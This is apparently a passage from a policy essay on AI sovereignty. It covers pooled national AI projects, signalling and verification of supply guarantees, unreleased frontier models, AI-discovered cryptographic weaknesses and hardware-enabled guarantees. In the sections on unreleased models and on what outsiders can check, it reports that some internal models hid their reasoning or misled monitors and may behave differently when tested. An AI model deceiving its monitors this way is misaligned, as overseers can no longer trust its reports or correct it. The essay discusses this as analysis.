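States that can't afford enough independence alone might be able to afford it together. Abecassis and colleagues, in their blueprint from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, propose a joint project for what they call "bridge powers", countries with talent and computing power but not enough of either to reach the frontier alone. They argue that only a partnership would give these countries competitive models and control over them at a bearable cost.

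Pooling saves money mainly on training. A model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or ten, so ten members can split that cost. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, and each member still has to pay for its own users. Members could also share the cost of cleaning data and having experts label it.

Suppose €60 million of the invented state's €80 million yearly bill goes on training and €20 million on running the model. With nine partners, it would pay €6 million for training, or €26 million in all. If the joint model is also better than the state's own, cutting the penalty for using it from €50 million to €20 million, membership costs €46 million a year. If the risk is 10% and membership removes half of it, membership saves €100 million, so it is worthwhile, unlike building alone. The second supplier is still cheaper, so the partnership needs to offer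 something more, such as influence, a domestic industry or protection against losing both suppliers at once.

The partners would start a long way behind. According to October 2025 figures cited by Abecassis and colleagues, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s between them. Colossus 2 alone now has about 19 times as much. The blueprint relies on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but nobody had begun building them by late November 2026. It also acknowledges that the partnership would need American chips for now, so the US government could still slow the partnership down. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less, and that the partnership could concentrate on more reliable models for demanding industries. That aim is reasonable, but more modest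 than matching the frontier in general.

Membership also replaces some distrust of Washington with distrust of the other members. The blueprint proposes only a few central facilities, because researchers and chips work better close together, so some members would not host one. The host countries could cut the others off, much as Iran never received enriched uranium from the Eurodif plant in which it held a stake. If the invented state saw a 3% yearly risk of being shut out at a cost of €1 billion, the expected loss of €30 million a year would reduce its gain from membership from €54 million to €24 million.

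The founders would have to choose how members get the model, and every option requires trust in somebody. A central body could run it for everyone, but members would then depend on that body for hosted access. Giving each member a copy of the weights would prevent a cut-off, but the model would be only as secure as the least secure member's computers. Publishing the weights would make it impossible to shut anyone out, but outsiders would get the benefits without contributing. Abecassis and colleagues expect the members' differing interests to make it hard for them to withhold the model from others. But the same proposal calls for quick decisions without lengthy searches for consensus, and a member that can't block a decision has less protection against its partners.

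Companies would face the same difficulty. AI developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, because a patent would reveal them. A French developer that brought its best training methods to the project would have to trust a German or Korean competitor not to use them elsewhere, and would have few ways to find out if the competitor did.

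## How secrecy feeds distrust and how far verification can replace trust

Partners in a joint AI project would share their methods more readily if each could check how the others used them. A fourth view of independent AI extends this reasoning to states and firms in general. It holds that they build their own AI because they cannot check the promises they depend on, so giving them ways to check would restrain them more than further promises would.

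The view that secrecy feeds distrust blames a lack of information, while the case for self-reliance rests on the difficulty of making binding promises. Fearon, whose model showed why a rising state cannot commit itself, also argued that states can end up at war because each has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve, and has reason to bluff. Inspection can reveal some of this information, but it does much less to stop a government that sincerely promises supply today from changing its mind in three years.

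### Why a true promise can be worthless

George Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, but a buyer doesn't and will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, the average gets worse, and buyers lower their offers.

In Akerlof's example, the cars' value to their owners is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. This is true at any price, so no cars are sold, even though every sale would have benefited both sides.

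A careful AI developer and a careless one can publish the same safety claims. Customers who can't tell them apart discount both, so the careful developer gains little from its care. Supply guarantees have the same weakness. Suppose the invented state with two suppliers thinks half of all producer-state governments are reliable, with a 4% yearly risk of a cut-off, and the other half are unreliable, with a 24% risk. It can't tell which kind it is dealing with, so it assumes the average risk of 14%. Staying would then cost €150 million a year and independence €130 million, so it builds its own capability. If the government was reliable, staying would have cost only €50 million, and the state spends an unnecessary €80 million a year because it couldn't tell whether the guarantee was credible.

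If a perfect check could show whether the other government was reliable, the state could keep relying on a reliable one and build its own AI only if the government was unreliable. The state's average cost would fall to €90 million a year, so it should be willing to pay up to €40 million a year for the check. Another promise from the government would be worth nothing to the state if an unreliable government would make the same promise.

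A promise is informative when it costs an unreliable party more than a reliable one. Suppose a supplier deposits €500 million with a neutral bank and forfeits it if service stops. The expected cost is €20 million a year for a supplier with a 4% annual risk of stopping service and €120 million for one with a 24% risk. If the business earns €60 million a year, only the reliable supplier will offer the deposit, so the customer can infer reliability from the offer even if the deposit is never forfeited. The signal would be weaker in AI, because a developer may know little more than its customers about what Washington will do next year.

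### Stronger models that stay inside

Anyone can test a released model, but developers also have models that outsiders never see. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had described an unreleased model that did noticeably better on many internal tasks. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said the model was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

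By November, the gap between internal and public models seemed to worry the developers' own employees. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest systems, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

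A foreign government would want a responsible developer to hold back a dangerous model, but this also makes it harder for that government to judge how far behind it is. The usual estimates, which put open-weight models a few months behind on most tests, compare them with closed models that the public can use. If developers have much better models in-house, a state that thinks it is four months behind may be further behind.

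Outsiders also cannot tell why a model has not appeared. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. It adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but VandeHei could not establish why the administration keeps this quiet. The agency's involvement was partly public. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

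If a bank in Seoul expected a new model and didn't get it, there would be at least three possible explanations. The developer may have found the model unsafe, the developer may want to keep the advantage for itself, or the US government may have blocked it. Only the last is a reason to look for a supplier outside the United States, and the bank can't tell whether that is what happened.

### The encryption warning

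The clearest case of secrecy affecting other governments concerns the mathematics that protects online communication. Anthropic was open about its findings in this area in July 2026, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm.

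Anthropic and OpenAI handled later findings very differently. VandeHei reports that both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been telling the US government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI later appeared to confirm they were still testing.

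The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The agency called the AI companies' discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The same day, the NSA and two other American bodies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but together they gave readers little idea of how worried to be. An American official would not say which companies had found the weaknesses, as Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports.

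Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

The most informative part of their statement is that both companies are moving up the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and disruptive, and they would be unlikely to do it for a weakness they considered trivial. Outsiders can't inspect the mathematics, but they can infer from this decision how seriously the people who have seen it take the weakness.

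### How other governments reacted

On 3 December a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission shared the concerns and assessment in the American warning, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that people need not worry about their bank accounts and that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

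The governments differed on how fast to move. Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* reports that the Commission announced no change to its timetable, under which member states should protect critical infrastructure by the end of 2030. But it urged quick adoption of its proposed Quantum Act, which would let it impose binding deadlines. Germany's cybersecurity agency said further advances might force organisations to upgrade much sooner than planned. Britain kept its targets of 2031 for priority systems and 2035 for the rest.

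In private, officials were less comfortable. Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, relaying a report by Politico, describes European officials who had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, expected Europeans to get the essential details late, if the companies published them at all. The Italian outlet TGCOM24 reported in a brief item, *L'IA può indebolire la crittografia*, that the heads of European intelligence services had held an emergency meeting.

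Allies had a further reason to be uneasy because the NSA, which received the details of the weaknesses, also reads foreign communications. It may intend to help allies fix the weaknesses, but they can't check whether it uses them in the meantime. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, saying that cooperation with the companies was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". Clayton also wrote that the companies must act in the interest of the world, but a European reader might reasonably think he gave American interests more attention.

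No government is known to have responded by starting an AI model of its own, though a few days is far too short a time to judge. Governments turned instead to post-quantum encryption, which works as a defence even if the flaw in the old encryption stays secret. They still have to trust the new encryption, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two earlier American encryption standards. But cryptographers from many countries, including several in Europe, designed the new standards and spent years attacking them in public, so European governments can rely on that record without relying on the NSA.

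### The case for secrecy

Publishing the weaknesses would have let European experts check them, but it would also have let anyone else exploit them. A stolen or published proof is enough to start designing an attack, while upgrading encryption across an economy takes years. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Full disclosure now would give every intelligence service and criminal group the method before most of their targets had upgraded their encryption.

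Washington could have told a few allied agencies privately, and perhaps it did, but each additional agency that knew the secret would have made a leak more likely. American intelligence officials already feared that China might steal the work from the companies. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

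That weakness also undermines the case for secrecy, because secrecy may keep information from allies without keeping it from rivals. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which kept its work from the public while Soviet spies passed much of it to Moscow. Ord concludes that even with security of that standard, key AI ideas would leak and rivals would remain close behind. Katja Grace studied Leó Szilárd, the physicist who urged colleagues in the 1930s to keep quiet about nuclear fission, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation as well as the trust it needs to cooperate with others.

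Secrecy between rivals could also make deterrence unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a possible future in which countries hold back from building dangerous AI because others threaten to sabotage the attempt. They think this arrangement would be stable only if each country could see the others' projects clearly. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the models but weak enough to let rival governments watch, and that balance seems very hard to strike.

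A company can sometimes show that it has a capability without revealing how it works. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can see whether it recovers the keys. A foreign agency could also create the keys itself, so that the company would only have to return the answers and could keep its method secret. Verification would be much harder for a result that only speeds up an attack that is still impractical. A computer-checked proof helps in those cases, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states what people think it does.

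### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have begun to let a few outsiders see more of what they keep from the public. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

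METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October, gives an idea of what such access can achieve. Anthropic had stated that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it based that judgment mostly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reassurance is therefore temporary, since the next models will be more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

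METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign ministry that read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This is a strong argument for inside access, and a reason for anyone without it to be careful about relying on published reports.

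A foreign government has some reason to accept METR's word in place of Anthropic's. METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is good evidence of independence, and it depends on its reputation for judgement rather than on selling models. But METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss. METR is also American, as are most of OpenAI's assessors, so its word may not reassure a government that fears the US government more than it fears Anthropic.

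A fallible assessor can still change a decision. Suppose an assessor examined the invented state's supplier, and was known to approve 90% of reliable suppliers and 30% of unreliable ones. Approval would raise the chance that the supplier was reliable from 50% to 75% and lower the estimated risk of a cut-off from 14% to 9%. The state would stay with the supplier, since building its own system is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 12%. If the state suspected that the assessor was under pressure and would approve 80% of unreliable suppliers, approval would lower the risk only to about 13.4%, and the state would still build. Governments that trust the assessor to different degrees can therefore make different decisions based on the same report.

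In practice, nobody offers this assessment. The embedded assessors study whether models are safe, and their findings bear on the developer's safety assurance. They have no access to the Commerce Department, so they can't say whether service will continue, and they can't see what intelligence agencies do with a model. A state that mainly feared a repeat of the events of June would learn very little from them about that risk.

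Governments can also have their own experts test models, as Britain did when its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. A government has less reason to doubt people it employs. But few countries have such an institute, and those that do still test only what the developer chooses to provide.

### Promises built into chips

Engineers might eventually be able to make some promises hard to break by building them into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie examine one proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in a study for the British research agency ARIA. The central part is a "guarantee processor", a small chip that sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and controls what it may do. In the most ambitious version, the system would work as follows:

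1. States agree on a design for the processor and the enclosure. They can review an existing design or develop a new one together. If they trust each other too little for either, two blocs can each supply a processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ.
2. Inspectors watch the factories and test the finished devices. Customers receive devices at random, so nobody can order a doctored batch.
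3. The states write rules for AI computing and sign them cryptographically. One rule might forbid training above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks.
4. The guarantee processor compares each job with the rules and blocks any job that breaks them. It accepts new rules only if all the states, or a large share of them, have signed.
5. If someone tries to open or alter the device, it disables itself.

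The signatures prevent a new government that dislikes the rules from rewriting them alone, which ordinary inspection cannot do. The system therefore addresses the commitment problem as well as hidden information. A state that can make its own chips could still leave by making chips without the guarantee processor, but this would take time and the others could respond.

Inspectors cannot take every device apart. If they thoroughly test a random one in 1,000, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* doctored devices is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 63% for 1,000 doctored devices and over 99% for 5,000. A state that wanted to secretly train a large forbidden model would need many doctored chips and would probably be caught. But a thief might need only one to copy a model's weights, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching it.

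For a dependent state, the most attractive use of the technology would be a new kind of supply guarantee. A producer state could irrevocably place its model on chips in the dependent state's own data centres. The dependent state could then use the model privately, but the enclosure would prevent it from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. This might suit both sides better than either hosted access or open weights, although the dependent state would still rely on the producer's goodwill for newer versions.

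The states would also have to be sure that the guarantee processor had no hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie warn that a flaw in the mechanism that licenses a chip to operate could let one bloc restrict another's chips, creating the kind of kill switch the processor was meant to rule out. They also worry that a state could find a way around the rules and use its signature to block the repair, leaving it the only state not bound by them.

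### Why weaker states might refuse a sovereignty guarantee

Aarne and Petrie use the term "sovereignty guarantee" for a state's assurance that its AI development will not threaten the sovereignty of others, even if that state becomes much more powerful than they are. This is a protection guarantee backed by technical measures, and it can take two forms. In one, the leading state promises not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. In the other, it promises not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten those countries.

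The promise about nuclear deterrents protects only states that have nuclear weapons or are protected by a state that has them. It would also be extremely hard to verify in the long run. The dangerous technology may be something nobody has thought of yet, so inspectors would have to follow the leading state's entire research effort. This might become less impractical if AI systems running on guarded chips did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

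The promise about weapons would protect more countries and is a form of arms control with better verification tools. Guarantee processors could, for example, show that an AI-controlled drone was configured only for defence. Aarne and Petrie call this one of their most speculative ideas. They also point out that it is hard for a chip to detect what a drone is carrying, or even that the chip is controlling a drone.

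A lagging state might refuse either version even if it could be verified perfectly, because accepting would let the leader move ahead as long as it avoided certain known technologies. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI lets one grow by 10% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years, the leader's economy is nearly twice as large. If a new technology then threatens the weaker state in a way the agreement does not cover, that state has to renegotiate from a much worse position.

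The lagging state may therefore prefer to use its present strength to demand a "balance-of-power guarantee", which would prevent anyone from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power used for training, share access to the best models, or give each bloc a veto over the largest new training runs. Several of these would be technically easier to verify than a sovereignty guarantee, since counting computing operations is simpler than deciding whether a research project could one day threaten a submarine. But the leading state would have to give up or share much of its lead, so it would much rather offer a sovereignty guarantee if it could make one believable.

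Better inspection wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much power each side will have. The fourth view is limited here because a state can fully believe an offer and still have good reason to reject it.

### What rivals have managed to share

Any system of this kind needs rivals to cooperate on sensitive technology. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and with China. According to Hatz's summary, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. More complex safety technology required close technical cooperation, in which each side risked exposing sensitive information.

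A state can share a simple idea with an adversary through a speech. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a bomb without a code. It wanted the Soviet Union to do something similar, and an American defence official described the concept in public in 1962. Soviet engineers could adopt the idea without learning how an American warhead worked.

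Protecting nuclear material across a whole country was far more complicated. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratory scientists spent years visiting each other's sites to install fences, sensors and accounting systems, which was possible because relations were unusually good. American and Chinese laboratories began similar exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. The safety problem remained, but the two sides no longer trusted each other enough to work on it together.

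The recipient can be as suspicious as the provider. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but had not supplied permissive action links. Pakistani officials feared that any American device in their warheads might contain a hidden kill switch. A government offered a sealed American chip would probably have the same fear.

AI safety methods vary in the same way. A developer can publish a list of tests for dangerous capabilities without giving much away, just as the American official could describe a lock. Teaching a rival to monitor a frontier model's reasoning may require revealing the model, and perhaps how its developer trained it. Ding's study discusses "permissive action links for AI" as a possible form of cooperation. The nuclear cases suggest that the general idea would spread quite easily, but that jointly designing a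 tamper-proof enclosure would require the kind of trust the enclosure was supposed to replace. Having two blocs build overlapping parts is meant to avoid this problem, but they would still need to agree on the component that compares the results.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Verification works best on things that leave physical traces or that customers can observe for themselves.

| Promise or claim | How an outsider could check it | How far this works now |
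|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Chip sales, power use and, one day, guarantee processors | Large sites are hard to hide, but the work inside them is not visible |
| Terms of access | Published rules, contracts and daily use | Well, where the terms are public |
| Equal versions for foreign customers | The same tests run from several countries | Fairly well for released models |
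| Strong safeguards | Attempts to break them | Finds failures but cannot rule out more |
| No hidden, stronger models | Access like an employee's | Only for assessors the developer admits |
| A well-aligned model | Tests, monitoring and study of its internal workings | Not reliably |
| A government's future intentions | None | Not at all |

Computing power is the most promising target for verification. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training still requires many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects relatively visible, though they warn that this could change. Verifying terms of access requires no new technology. Washington could publish its criteria for restricting a model, and allies could then check whether it followed them. Publishing the criteria would cost far less than a worldwide system of guarded chips. Had they already been published, customers would have known in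 June whether the order was an exception or a policy.

Alignment is much harder to verify because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Internal models have reportedly given monitors misleading explanations, so a model that passes a test could be safe or could have learned what examiners want to see. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect catastrophe by default, say the field has little to no understanding of how such systems function. Researchers elsewhere are more hopeful, but METR's doubts about its own methods support the narrower point that nobody can yet certify a frontier model as aligned.

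Inspectors can't verify a government's future intentions because the government hasn't formed them yet. An examiner in Washington in 2024 could not have reported what an official would decide in June 2026. Outsiders can only check whether a government still has the means to cut them off and whether doing so would harm its own interests.

A dependent state can at least verify its own side of the arrangement by disconnecting the foreign service for a day, running its ministries on the stored model, and seeing what stops working. The test requires nobody's permission and reveals no secrets. It would also let the state measure *L*, the damage from a cut-off, instead of guessing it.
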